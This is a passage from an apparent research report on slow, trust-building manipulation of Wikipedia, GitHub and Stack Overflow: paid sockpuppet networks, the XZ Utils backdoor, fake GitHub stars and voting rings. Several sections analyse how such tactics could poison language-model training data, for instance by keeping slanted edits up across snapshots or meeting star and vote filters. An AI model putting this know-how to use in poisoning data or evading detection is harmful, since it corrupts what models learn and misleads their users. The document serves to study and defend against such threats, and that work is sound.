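This suggests that a site worried about networks of accounts should put more effort into linking accounts than into raising thresholds. Doubling the requirement to 1,000 honest edits would raise the work per success from 5.4 hours to about 9.8, but every honest newcomer would have to meet it too. A 50% chance of linking the ten accounts would raise the work to 23 hours without adding any for newcomers, though it would not affect a manipulator who uses only one account.

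The weakest assumption is that h stays constant. A dozen slanted edits that all favour the same company look deliberate, even if each one alone would look like an honest mistake. If the risk starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each slanted edit, the expected number before exposure falls from 99 to about 11. Growing trust could instead lower the risk. The model also leaves out what happens to the earlier edits after exposure. If other editors leave them in place, as the Anti-Defamation League complains they do, a ban prevents only the manipulator's future edits.

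### Whether the honest work outweighs the harm

In the example, the manipulator makes 500 useful edits and 19 slanted ones, so Wikipedia may benefit overall. The harm would cancel the benefit if each slanted edit did about 26 times as much damage as a useful edit does good.

Slanted edits can outweigh the honest work that earned a manipulator's reputation more easily than it might seem. The manipulator picks honest work that is quick and uncontroversial, such as fixing a spelling mistake or adding a category, and saves the slanted edits for where they will most help the cause. The honest work may be nearly worthless, and Wikipedia can take extended confirmed rights away from someone who reached 500 edits by making trivial ones. One misleading sentence about a drug's side effects could easily do more harm than 500 spelling corrections do good. But if the slanted edit is a flattering paragraph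 about the founder of a mattress company, the corrections may well do more good than the paragraph does harm.

The imbalance is greater for language models, because they learn almost nothing from spelling corrections. In code, a single change can do more harm than years of good work did good, as when a trusted maintainer hid malicious code in the compression library XZ Utils.

The objection is more useful as advice on what a site should require before trusting a contributor. A 30-day wait produces nothing for the site, while 500 edits or 2,000 points' worth of good answers give it useful work even if the contributor turns out to be a fraud. But the objection doesn't justify tolerating a manipulator whom editors have identified, because they can ban the account and keep its 500 good edits.

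## Concealed account networks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors have uncovered many groups of concealed accounts, but most of the people running them made little effort to earn trust. PR firms and fraudsters ran the largest groups, and they only needed a flattering article to stay up until the client paid. The cases closest to slow manipulation involved people who already had standing on Wikipedia. In one, a political campaign worked with a respected editor, and in another, nationalist administrators controlled a smaller language edition for a decade.

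### Networks for hire

Wiki-PR, a consulting firm in Austin, Texas, began selling Wikipedia editing to businesses in 2010. It advertised a network of established editors and administrators and claimed more than 12,000 clients. In 2013, after an investigation that began in 2012, Wikipedia's administrators blocked more than 250 accounts, and the community banned the firm and everyone who worked for it.

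The firm placed material on websites that publish submissions from anyone, then cited it in its clients' articles. The same websites kept appearing in articles about unrelated companies, which helped expose the network. Several clients then confirmed the firm's role to journalists. Its chief executive said that it paid hundreds of real people, who were not sockpuppets. If so, some of the accounts had separate owners, but they still hid who was paying them.

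In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation changed its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose who they work for. Former employees of Status Labs, another firm started by Wiki-PR's founders, later said that it had kept editing clients' articles anyway.

The Orangemoody network, named after the first account that editors found, was larger and cruder. Its members looked for businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected, then demanded money to publish the articles and protect them from deletion. They may have helped to get some of the articles deleted beforehand. After a two-month investigation, administrators blocked 381 accounts in August 2015, and editors deleted more than 200 articles. Some members had fooled business owners by posing as administrators, but they had no extra rights on the site.

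A much smaller network made the most durable edits. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* reported that the PR firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to edit articles about its clients, after Wikipedia's editors had caught Portland doing this itself. Six former employees told the Bureau about the work. Some of it was for the government of Qatar, and those edits added caveats to critical reporting on the country or buried it under more favourable material. Portland and Qatar did not respond to the Bureau's questions.

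U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* says that the contractor was Web3 Consulting and that the network had 26 sockpuppets. In 2020 and 2021, the accounts edited the article on AGRA, a Nairobi-based agricultural organisation partly funded by the Gates Foundation. One account moved the deadline for AGRA's goals from 2020 to 2021. Another deleted a section on evaluations of AGRA, including a study that found it was failing to meet those goals, and replaced it with a list of AGRA's own publications. AGRA confirmed hiring the PR firm Portland but said it knew nothing of Web3. The Gates Foundation denied any part in editing pages about AGRA.

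Timothy Wise, who wrote the deleted study, also wrote The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026), so that account comes from an interested party, but the edits are in the article's public history. Editors restored the research only after the Bureau published its investigation, so the slanted version stood for at least four years. Administrators had already banned the accounts that wrote it by the time the Bureau published, so the Anti-Defamation League's complaint that bans leave the banned editors' work in place was true here, though the subject is far from the league's own concerns.

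Wise found one more deletion in the same article. In July 2021 someone without an account removed a long section of criticism and inserted a defence of AGRA's policy on genetically modified crops. Other editors restored the section the same day. Comparing the two deletions suggests that even an ordinary registered account may attract less suspicion than no account, but two edits are too few to rule out luck or a difference in who was watching.

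After Elon Musk endorsed a post that used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's story to call Wikipedia corrupt, the Bureau replied that its reporting had shown how hard it is to publish misinformation there. That can be true even though the AGRA edits lasted for years. Most attempts may fail within days, while the few that get past the first readers stay until someone has a reason to check them again.

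### Election campaigns

In September 2026 an account called 4hgoat rewrote part of the article on Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate for the US House of Representatives in Arizona. *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the account deleted a description of Shah as a moderate and added that Shah had taken part in a health-care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America. A week later the account added that opponents had called Shah a socialist. The edited text resembled the Republican Party's campaign material. An administrator restored the earlier wording after two and a half weeks, during which people viewed the page about 10,800 times.

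Administrators blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts. Some shared devices and locations, and others tried to restore the disputed text minutes or hours after an earlier account was blocked. Nine of the 13 had made 163 edits to pages about competitive races in the ten weeks before the election, mostly in five Republican-held districts that Democrats were targeting. The blocks show that the accounts were connected, but not who directed them or whether anyone paid for the work.

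*A presidential candidate's team takes on Wikipedia* (Jules* and Smallbones, 2022) describes WikiZédia, a secret group of about a dozen supporters of Éric Zemmour, a far-right candidate in France's 2022 presidential election. The campaign's head of digital operations led the group through private chats. The campaign had little time to build trust on Wikipedia before the election, but one of its members already had a long record there. One of the group's aims was to mention Zemmour in as many articles as possible, for instance by adding his opinion of wind turbines to the article about them.

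The member with the long record, who used the name Cheep, had made more than 160,000 contributions since 2008. In December 2021 Cheep added a photograph of two leaders of France's wartime Vichy government to Zemmour's article, with a caption calling their responsibility for the Holocaust in France "subject to debate". Zemmour holds this view, but it contradicts a broad consensus among historians. Despite Cheep's strong reputation, other editors fought the provocative changes to this closely watched page, and Cheep came close to a short block. Even so, Cheep had more success than the rest of the group.

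Vincent Bresson, a journalist who had joined the campaign undercover, exposed the group. His publishers passed the group's chats to one of the article's two authors, an experienced French editor, who was astonished to find Cheep's name in them. Of the 68 French administrators who voted, 60 chose to ban all seven editors involved. Maggie Dennis, a vice president of the Wikimedia Foundation, later announced that the foundation had banned four people from all its sites for actions over eight months. She called the operation a disinformation campaign meant to influence a national election.

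WikiZédia comes close to slow manipulation but lacks a long-term plan, because Cheep had already been editing for years when Zemmour ran for president.

### A ten-year hoax

In one of Wikipedia's longest deceptions, an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles between 2012 and 2022 about invented parts of medieval Russian history, including a silver mine at Kashin. Zhemao worked alone and had no known client. Zhemao read Russian sources through machine translation, made up details to fill the gaps, and wrote further articles to support the earlier inventions. An article about one invented siege also appeared on the English Wikipedia.

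Zhemao posed as a scholar of Russian history and used sockpuppets. The fabrications were also hard to detect because few people could check a Chinese article against Russian books about a minor medieval war. A Chinese novelist looking for material finally noticed that the sources did not support the story.

A hoax could last that long without a made-up scholar behind it. In 2005 an unregistered user who was active on the English Wikipedia for eleven minutes created an unsourced, two-sentence article about an Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens. The name was probably "Jared Owens" with different spacing. The article survived for almost ten years because hardly anyone had a reason to read it. Zhemao's reputation probably did help protect the 200 hoax articles, since some were long and detailed and each new one gave people another reason to check the rest.

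| Case | Who ran it | Accounts | Known activity | What changed | How long it stood | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PR | US consulting firm | over 250 | 2010–2013 | Articles promoting clients | unknown | Repeated use of the same weak sources, then clients' statements |
| Orangemoody | Unidentified fraudsters | 381 | up to August 2015 | Over 200 promotional articles | unknown | Two-month investigation by editors |
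| Web3 Consulting | Contractor for Portland | 26 | 2020–2021 on AGRA | Criticism removed | At least four years on AGRA | Editors found the accounts; former Portland staff and a journalist revealed the clients |
| 4hgoat | Unidentified | 13 | Ten weeks in 2026 | Democrats presented as socialists | Two and a half weeks for Shah | Shared devices and repeated edits |
| WikiZédia | Zemmour's campaign | About a dozen members | Eight months to February 2022 | Zemmour made more prominent, and his views favoured | unknown | Undercover journalist |
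| Zhemao | One person | One main account and sockpuppets | 2012–2022 | Over 200 articles of invented history | Up to ten years | A reader who checked the sources |

The longer an edit stands, the more of the Wikipedia snapshots used for training can include it. The rewrite of Shah's article could enter only a copy made during those two and a half weeks. The slanted AGRA article could enter any copy made over at least four years, including the one from March 2023 that the Olmo 3 developers used. Training on that copy would not have revealed that anything was missing, because a deletion leaves no trace in the text.

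### Infiltration and capture

The Wikimedia Foundation's most direct allegation of infiltration, or entryism, concerns the Chinese Wikipedia. In September 2021, the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users and removed administrator rights from 12 others after investigating members of an unofficial group called Wikimedians of Mainland China. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) gives the group's size as almost 300. The Foundation said that infiltration had reached elected positions and posts with access to personal data. It also described people "deliberately seeking to ingratiate themselves with their communities" to gain access and advance an agenda, in a passage quoted by Miller and colleagues.

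This closely resembles the strategy Miller and colleagues warn about, and they call it perhaps the most explicit example. However, the published details are more about how other editors were treated than about the content of articles. Global Voices' *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (2021) describes screenshots of a chat in which members discussed reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security police. Hong Kong Free Press mentions earlier reports that users had organised votes outside Wikipedia to get mainland administrators elected.

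The link to the Chinese government is also uncertain. According to The Next Web's *Why Wikimedia banned seven Chinese based editors for ‘infiltration’* (2021), the Foundation found that some editors had used their positions to promote what they understood to be China's aims. But Dennis told the BBC that she was not in a position to "point fingers at the Chinese state". Patriotic volunteers could have behaved in much the same way without instructions.

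The Croatian Wikipedia is the best example of clear damage to content. A group of nationalist editors and administrators controlled it for about a decade. Miller and colleagues, citing an assessment that the Wikimedia Foundation commissioned, say that the group played down the crimes of the Ustashe, the regime that ruled Croatia in alliance with Nazi Germany. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, reports that the group's leader, an administrator called Kubura, also used sockpuppets. The group's administrators often permanently blocked editors who tried to remove the bias.

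The group kept control of the Croatian Wikipedia after it was exposed. A national newspaper put the story on its front page in September 2013, and two days later Croatia's education minister told pupils not to use the site. Editors from across Wikipedia's language editions did not ban Kubura until November 2020. Exposure had usually led to blocks within weeks on the English Wikipedia, but on the Croatian Wikipedia the group itself held the power to block accounts.

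Unlike the infiltrators that Miller and colleagues imagine, the Croatian administrators made little secret of their politics. According to the assessment, as quoted by Cyber Security News, they believed the site belonged to the Croatian nation-state and should reflect patriotic, conservative views. They hid their extra accounts, but probably believed much of what they wrote. A community can therefore produce the result an infiltrator would want without any outside planning.

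The facts are most disputed in the Middle Eastern case. Kolbe, Rasberry and colleagues (2023) report that the Foundation began investigating alleged conflict-of-interest editing in January 2022 and banned 16 editors that December. Ten, including seven administrators, worked on the Arabic Wikipedia and six on the Persian one. The Foundation said users with close connections to "external parties" had coordinated their edits to advance those parties' aims, but it did not name the parties.

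A month later, the campaign group DAWN and the Lebanese group SMEX published *Saudi Arabia Government Agents Infiltrate Wikipedia, Sentence Independent Wikipedia Administrators to Prison*, which claimed that all 16 banned users were Saudis serving as government agents. It also revealed that two Saudi editors, Osama Khalid and Ziyad Alsufyani, were serving prison sentences of 32 and eight years. The Foundation replied that it had made no finding of Saudi government infiltration and that the 2020 arrests were unrelated to the bans.

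*Coverage of 2022 bans reveals editors serving long sentences in Saudi Arabia* (Kolbe and JPxG, 2023) criticised both the campaigners and the Foundation. The campaigners wrongly described 16 Saudi administrators, since only seven of those banned were administrators on the Arabic Wikipedia and six of the 16 did not mainly edit in Arabic. SMEX later said it could not verify where seven of the 16 lived. The Foundation's assurance that administrators have no ranks was not very convincing either, because two of the banned users could see private data about other accounts. Three of the four founders of the Foundation's official Saudi affiliate were also among those banned.

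The Foundation's decision to ban so many senior editors at once is reasonable evidence that it found something serious, but only weak evidence of which government, if any, was involved. The Arabic community voted 38 to two to protest that it had received no explanation, and the Foundation replied that publishing more could put people in danger. Both positions are understandable, but outsiders still cannot check the most important claim of infiltration in the Arab world.

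### Searching for Russian editors

Miller and colleagues looked for signs of state activity in Wikipedia's public data. Their study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that researches extremism and disinformation, started from the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war, which had 7,905 edits by 1,766 users by March 2022. The researchers selected the 89 editors whom Wikipedia had since blocked, so they did not have to judge for themselves who had broken the rules. They then removed three malfunctioning bots, which left 86 editors.

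Administrators had blocked 41 of the 86 over suspected sockpuppetry or other use of multiple accounts, and the rest for reasons including vandalism and abuse of other editors. The 86 had made 681 edits to the article. The researchers checked every website these edits cited and found that 22 edits cited outlets they classed as state-sponsored or state-affiliated. They judged 16 of the 22 to be contentious and consistent with Kremlin narratives. For example, some cast doubt on pro-Western accounts of events, and others added statements from the Kremlin.

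The sixteen edits make up about 2% of the blocked editors' contributions to the article and 0.2% of all its edits. These figures could understate the problem, because slanted edits don't have to cite state media and editors who were never blocked could have made others. The study found suspicious material but did not show a large campaign.

The researchers also mapped which other pages the blocked editors had worked on, and suggested that some operators divide their edits among several accounts to avoid notice. As an example, they cite an administrator's notes on two accounts that both edited mostly articles about airports, plane crashes and politics, but hardly ever the same ones. One account edited the iPhone 12 article, and the other edited the iPhone 13 articles. The example is good evidence that the tactic exists, but it has no connection to Russia or the war.

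Comparing links gave a more direct lead. An unregistered editor who had not been blocked had added the same link to the war article as two known sockpuppets, with almost the same wording. Searches like this could help investigators find accounts they would otherwise miss.

When the researchers looked for state-affiliated links across all the pages the 86 blocked editors had edited, the top result was a list of traffic accidents. Pages on a Formula One season and the Chinese actress Fan Bingbing also appeared. Such links are often innocent, since Russian news outlets are an obvious source for Russian car crashes. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the blocked editors with ordinary ones, so the study could not show whether the blocked editors cited state media unusually often.

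Some news coverage nonetheless treated the study as proof of Russian government editing. Smallbones (2022), in *From Russia with WikiLove*, corrects that reading but believes, based on journalists' investigations, that Russian agents do edit Wikipedia. The article also describes sockpuppets that edited pages about Russia's richest businessmen. About 50 accounts that Wikipedia later blocked had edited the page on Roman Abramovich, and about 30 had edited the page on Oleg Deripaska. The case with the clearest attribution is that of Alisher Usmanov, whose PR firm admitted in 2012 to editing his page, which was reputation work that needed no Kremlin involvement.

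### Who had real standing

Most of the known networks either worked for paying clients or lasted only a short time, and few of their accounts seem to have had much standing. Companies want their articles published quickly and political campaigns want results before polling day, so neither has much reason to spend three years preparing an account for difficult work.

People who don't have time to build up a trusted account can recruit an editor who already has one. Mediapart reports that Istrat, a French PR agency, used a regular Wikipedia contributor to change pages in defence of Uber. Cheep's 160,000 contributions would have taken a new account many years to make. Miller and colleagues' interviewees had seen paid editors obtain administrator or patroller rights, though most lost them after being discovered. One interviewee described a company that paid Ukrainian Wikipedia editors to withdraw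 proposals to delete its clients' articles.

Recruiting a respected editor avoids most of the work of building trust, but it creates a witness who can report the offer or later confess, and who has a reputation to lose. Recruitment also gets around any defence that relies on an account's early history, because that history is honest. A sudden change in what a veteran edits may be more useful evidence than anything the veteran did as a newcomer.

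### The cases nobody has found

Known cases are a poor sample of all cases, because operations with many accounts are easier to find. Suppose each account has a small chance q of exposing its whole operation, independently of the others. For an operation with n accounts:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, someone with one account has a 2% chance of exposure, an operation the size of Web3's has about a 41% chance, and one the size of Orangemoody would almost certainly be exposed. If 1,000 people each ran one concealed account and ten firms each ran 26, editors would expect to find about 20 of the people and four of the firms. The firms would then make up a sixth of the known cases but only 1% of all cases. Journalists would also be more likely to write about the firms. These numbers are invented, but large operations would be overrepresented among known cases with other numbers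 too.

Lists of known cases also underrepresent patient manipulators. One who began in 2022 and goes undetected for ten years will not appear in any list until 2032. Editors more easily find careless people, such as those who keep citing the same websites or restore a deleted sentence within minutes. The known cases therefore probably make concealed editing look larger in scale, shorter-lived and clumsier than it is.

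This does not justify assuming that many skilled manipulators are at work. Long operations with staff tend to leak, and insiders or undercover reporters were crucial in both the Portland and WikiZédia cases. Suppose five governments had each run a programme of patient accounts for ten years. If each programme had a 5% chance of a leak per year, all five would stay secret only about 8% of the time. At 1% per year, they would stay secret about 60% of the time. Nobody knows the real rate, but the lack of such leaks is stronger evidence against large, staffed programmes than against a few people who keep quiet.

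The evidence indicates that concealed slanted edits can last for years and that people with real standing sometimes make them. It is unknown whether anyone has deliberately built up a set of trusted accounts over many years with no visible connection between them. The Chinese case comes closest to this, but most of the evidence for it is not public.

### Large and small language editions

A group can take over a Wikipedia edition much more easily when it has few administrators. The Arabic Wikipedia had 26 administrators for 1.2 million articles when the Foundation banned seven of them, or 27%. Seven administrators on the English Wikipedia would be less than 1% of the total. In a small edition, a group of friends can plausibly win most of the important positions and then decide who may challenge them.

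Removing the group also does more damage there. The Arabic community said the bans had set it back years, partly because two of the seven had operated useful bots. After the Foundation acted on the Chinese Wikipedia, The Signpost (2021), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, carried a complaint that a third of the Chinese site's administrators were gone. Newcomers in mainland China often need an administrator to register an account for them, because they edit through VPNs that Wikipedia blocks. Some had waited weeks for a reply.

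Miller and colleagues' interviewees explained that each language edition keeps its own list of banned sources, so an outlet that English editors reject may still be acceptable in a smaller edition. But the English edition has the most readers and is the most attractive target for anyone who wants to influence world opinion.

An edition's size gives much less protection against a single bad article. The AGRA edits and Jar'Edo Wens both survived for years on the English Wikipedia, the largest edition, and the Chinese edition that held Zhemao's stories is also large. Their survival depended on whether anyone who knew the subject was reading. A manipulator can probably change one obscure article in any language, but has a much better chance of controlling the rules in a small edition.

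Taking over a small Wikipedia edition would not necessarily determine a language model's output. A model trained on many languages would also learn about the Ustashe from English and German texts, which the Croatian administrators did not control. The risk of distorted output is greater on local politicians and events that only Croatian writers cover.

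## Long-built trust abused on GitHub and Stack Overflow

The clearest known case of slow manipulation happened at XZ Utils, a small project whose free compression tools are used by many Linux systems. A contributor called "Jia Tan" spent more than two years earning control of the project and then hid a backdoor (a concealed way into a computer) in it. On Stack Overflow, the known abuse of trust has been quicker and cruder.

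### How Jia Tan took over XZ Utils

Lasse Collin had worked on the XZ file format since 2005 and maintained the project without pay. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan first sent a harmless patch, or proposed change, to the project's mailing list in October 2021. More patches followed that look fine in retrospect.

In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four of them. A month later "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised, and later explained that the delays were partly due to long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested passing part of the work to someone else. Kumar asked why Jia Tan couldn't make the changes directly. By the end of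 June, Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

Each step toward the backdoor had a plausible innocent explanation. Jia Tan had direct access to the code by December 2022 and published a release in March 2023. The Intercept (2024) explains that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. Jia Tan also gained influence over the checks that might have revealed a problem, arranging in March to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service. In June a contributor called Hans Jansen supplied a speed improvement that the backdoor would later depend on, and in July Jia Tan disabled the feature behind it during Google's tests.

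In February 2024, Jia Tan put most of the backdoor into compressed files that looked like samples for testing XZ, which reviewers had little reason to examine. The instruction that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the public code repository. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ indirectly. The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on such a machine without logging in. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) points out that nobody knows what the attacker planned to run.

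Andres Freund, who was not a security researcher, found the backdoor while looking into odd behaviour on a development version of Debian, a Linux distribution. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) describes remote logins that used too much processor time and errors from a memory-checking tool. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund published the finding on 29 March, five weeks after the first release with the backdoor. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux, but Jia Tan and Jansen were urging distributions to adopt the latest release.

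At the end of February, a developer proposed a change to another Linux component that would have stopped the login program from loading XZ. One security researcher speculated that Jia Tan knew this was coming and rushed the release. If so, with more time Jia Tan might have produced a version that caused no noticeable delay.

### Was it planned from the start?

The XZ case meets all three conditions for slow manipulation: a hidden identity, useful work that earned trust, and the use of that trust to add something meant to last. Public emails and dated code changes document the work, the pressure on Collin, the transfer of control and the backdoor, but the plan behind them is an inference.

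Jia Tan could have been an honest volunteer whom someone later hacked, bribed or threatened. Freund thought hacking was the less likely explanation, because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing "fixes" for the backdoor's side effects on several mailing lists. Bribery or threats are harder to rule out, but the pressure on Collin began just six months after the first patch. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that the email addresses it came from appeared nowhere else online, not even in leaked data.

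*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that in November 2021 Jia Tan replaced a function in another project with a less secure one, and the project accepted the change. This may be an earlier sign of the XZ attack, but the connection is uncertain. Someone very likely planned the infiltration from an early stage and ran at least some of the supporting accounts, but the evidence doesn't identify who.

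Wikipedia has no documented case as complete as this one. Cheep, the editor who helped Éric Zemmour's campaign, had been editing for years before the campaign began, whereas Jia Tan seems to have built a record in order to carry out the attack. GitHub's newer controls on outside contributors would not have stopped the attack, because Collin had made Jia Tan a maintainer.

The attacker spent 28 months preparing, and one discovery ended the operation, but success could have given the attacker access to a large number of servers. Few slanted edits to a Wikipedia article would justify that much effort and risk.

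Attackers can also add malicious code more quickly by hijacking a maintainer's account, which lets them use the maintainer's reputation instead of building their own. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes planted backdoors in open-source projects as "relatively uncommon" but notes that reports of them have continued for years. In one incident, someone planted a backdoor in the programming language PHP, but developers found it before an official release.

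### The Linux patch test

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send patches to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to try to test whether reviewers would catch deliberately flawed code. They called the patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to code). According to the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the researchers sent four patches, one of which was actually valid, and none got past review.

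Three flawed patches are too few to measure how well review works. Reviewers who missed half of such patches would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The researchers also used invented names rather than those of established contributors, so they could not learn whether reviewers check a trusted person's work less carefully.

The aftermath produced better evidence of how often reviewers miss mistakes. In April 2021 the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the university after its researchers sent more poor patches, which the university says were honest. Kernel developers then rechecked 435 older commits linked to the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and another 25 had already been fixed by later commits. If the university submitted all its earlier work in good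 faith, as it says, reviewers had let through honest mistakes in at least 64 commits, about 15% of those rechecked, and would presumably let through some deliberate ones too.

It is also difficult to tell a malicious change from an ordinary bug, since both can do the same damage. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that participants at an industry meeting made this point, and that some of them treated every commit as potentially malicious. One suggested requiring several people to check each commit, but a project like XZ Utils doesn't have that many. By 2023 it had two maintainers, and one was the attacker.

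The ethical dispute was mainly about consent. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the researchers who had first complained about the study argued that wasting people's time without their consent was a harm, and that deceiving them made it worse. Another commenter cited the Belmont Report, a set of US principles for research on people that requires informed consent. A critic compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. Others replied that employers authorise such tests and staff usually agree to monitoring, but the kernel developers had not agreed to anything.

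The critic also argued that a real attacker would not have published a paper afterwards, so the flawed patches might never have been discovered. This is a good reason to want such tests, but who may run them is a separate question. The researchers withdrew their paper and apologised. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, played down the technical damage but called the study "obviously a breach of trust".

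Machek (2021), a kernel developer, asked in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* whether the kernel community owed the university an apology too. Machek noted that Kroah-Hartman was still accusing the university of bad-faith commits in late April 2021, although the deception had taken place in 2020.

A study of whether trust weakens review would be harder to justify than the Minnesota test, because researchers would have to deceive a community for months or years. The best evidence will therefore probably keep coming from real attacks.

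### Farmed records and bought stars

Some GitHub users make themselves look experienced without doing useful work. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Pursell, 2024), a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation, describes accounts that comment on or approve issues and pull requests that projects closed long ago. The approvals don't change the software, but they make the accounts appear to have taken part in well-known projects. Pursell treated the farming as confirmed but its use in attacks as unknown.

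This is a weaker version of Jia Tan's approach. A maintainer who reads the old threads will see that the account contributed nothing, although a recruiter or an automated rule that counts activity may not. (An AI agent called Kai Gritun has since built a record through actual code contributions, which are harder to dismiss.)

People can also buy popularity for a GitHub repository. Users star a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation, and sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched public GitHub activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. Some accounts starred one repository and then did almost nothing else. Others belonged to groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within 30 days of one another.

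The researchers flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars, then excluded repositories that gained little from them, since sellers' accounts may star popular projects as camouflage. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. At their peak in July 2024, fake-star campaigns involved 17% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars that month.

Nobody can check directly whether a particular star is fake, so the researchers tested their method by looking at which repositories had disappeared. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This strongly suggests that the method finds abuse, although GitHub may have removed some of the repositories for piracy rather than fake stars.

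Most of this fraud was fast, with about 84% of the repositories active for less than ten days. Many had names that advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. He and colleagues infer that most of these were malware in disguise. An AI developer who copies GitHub once a year would miss most of the repositories.

The six million figure is a poor measure of the risk to training data, because someone trying to influence that data would need far fewer stars. The OLMo 2 developers required only two stars per repository, while the study excluded any repository with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars. The study would therefore miss a person who obtained just enough stars to pass a training filter and then left a respectable-looking repository online for years.

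### Voting rings on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow has dealt with fake votes almost since it opened. Stack Overflow (2009) announced that it could automatically detect sockpuppets used for voting, and would delete them and cancel their votes. It kept the details secret so that cheats could not evade detection.

In *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021) studied 1,697 posts from the forums where users discuss Stack Overflow and its parent network. The most common complaint was about voting rings, whose members vote for one another's posts. In one case, students apparently from one university created dozens of accounts, posted poor questions, answered them with mostly copied text and voted the results up. Other users made pointless edits to collect the two points for each approved suggestion, or offered a reward for the best answer and gave it to a friend.

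Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then wrote programs to find suspicious users. One looked for isolated groups whose members answered each other unusually fast, accepted all of each other's answers or posted near-identical text. Another looked for sudden jumps in a user's score. Stack Overflow had already taken points away from around 60–80% of the users these programs flagged. The others may have been innocent, or Stack Overflow may have missed them. In some suspected rings it had penalised only one or two members, and many people who had lost points were still active.

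A small voting ring could supply the five votes that the OLMo 2 developers required an answer to have. If Stack Overflow cancels those votes after a developer has copied the site, the copy will still contain the answer and its inflated score. Nobody has documented a ring formed to influence training data, and members of the known rings mostly wanted reputation points.

### Answers that recommended malware

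Attackers have also used Stack Overflow answers to spread malicious software, but they built very little trust first. In May 2024, an account about two days old told people with programming problems to install a package called pytoileur, which had nothing to do with their questions. *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign* (2024), by the software security firm Sonatype, says the package downloaded software that could spy on users and steal from them. The package had 264 downloads when Sonatype reported it, a day after it was published. It is unknown how many of those came from Stack Overflow.

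In *StackExchange Abused to Spread Malicious Python Package That Drains Victims' Crypto Wallets*, Gelb and Zornstein describe a slightly more careful attack that summer. The attacker published a harmless package on 25 June, replaced it with malicious versions on 3 July, and then wrote a detailed answer in a Stack Exchange thread with thousands of views. The answer recommended a package named after Raydium, a cryptocurrency service with no official Python package. Installing that package also installed the malicious one. At least one victim lost everything in a cryptocurrency wallet.

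The attacker spent only eight days on good behaviour, and relied less on the account's reputation than on readers' trust in Stack Exchange and an answer that looked competent. A long record would probably not be worth the effort for this kind of fraud, which needs only a few people to install the package before someone notices. A manipulator who wants text in a training corpus, however, needs it to stay up until someone copies the site.

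### Insecure code that people copied

Honest mistakes show how widely a single Stack Overflow answer can spread. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for 1,161 insecure code snippets. *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) quotes the main result, which is that 15.4% of the apps contained security-related code from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those, or about 197,000 apps, contained at least one insecure snippet. Some of these apps may have used the code harmlessly, but the researchers also counted a snippet as insecure only when they could demonstrate it.

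Estimates of how much Stack Overflow code is insecure differ greatly because researchers counted different things. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) summarises several studies. In one, a classifier trained on examples of security-related code rated 30% of 3,834 snippets insecure. In another, researchers checked 529,054 blocks of Python code of all kinds for six bad practices and found them in 3,685, or 0.7%. Most code on the site has little to do with security, so the lower figure is the better guide to the site as a whole.

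Errors can also remain in copied code after the original is corrected. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) describes an accepted answer with code from Hadoop, a data-processing system. Hadoop's developers later changed their version, but the answer kept the old code, including a timing bug.

Copying into public repositories matters more for training data than copying into Android apps, which developers of language models don't normally collect. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* cites research that found a substantial number of insecure C++ snippets from Stack Overflow in GitHub projects. A planted snippet could spread the same way and reach models such as Olmo 3, whose developers list GitHub but not Stack Exchange as a source. However, all the studies concern accidental flaws, and nobody has shown that an attacker planted a snippet and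 got it copied widely. A slanted explanation posted with the code would often not be copied, because people usually need only the code.

### A shrinking Stack Overflow

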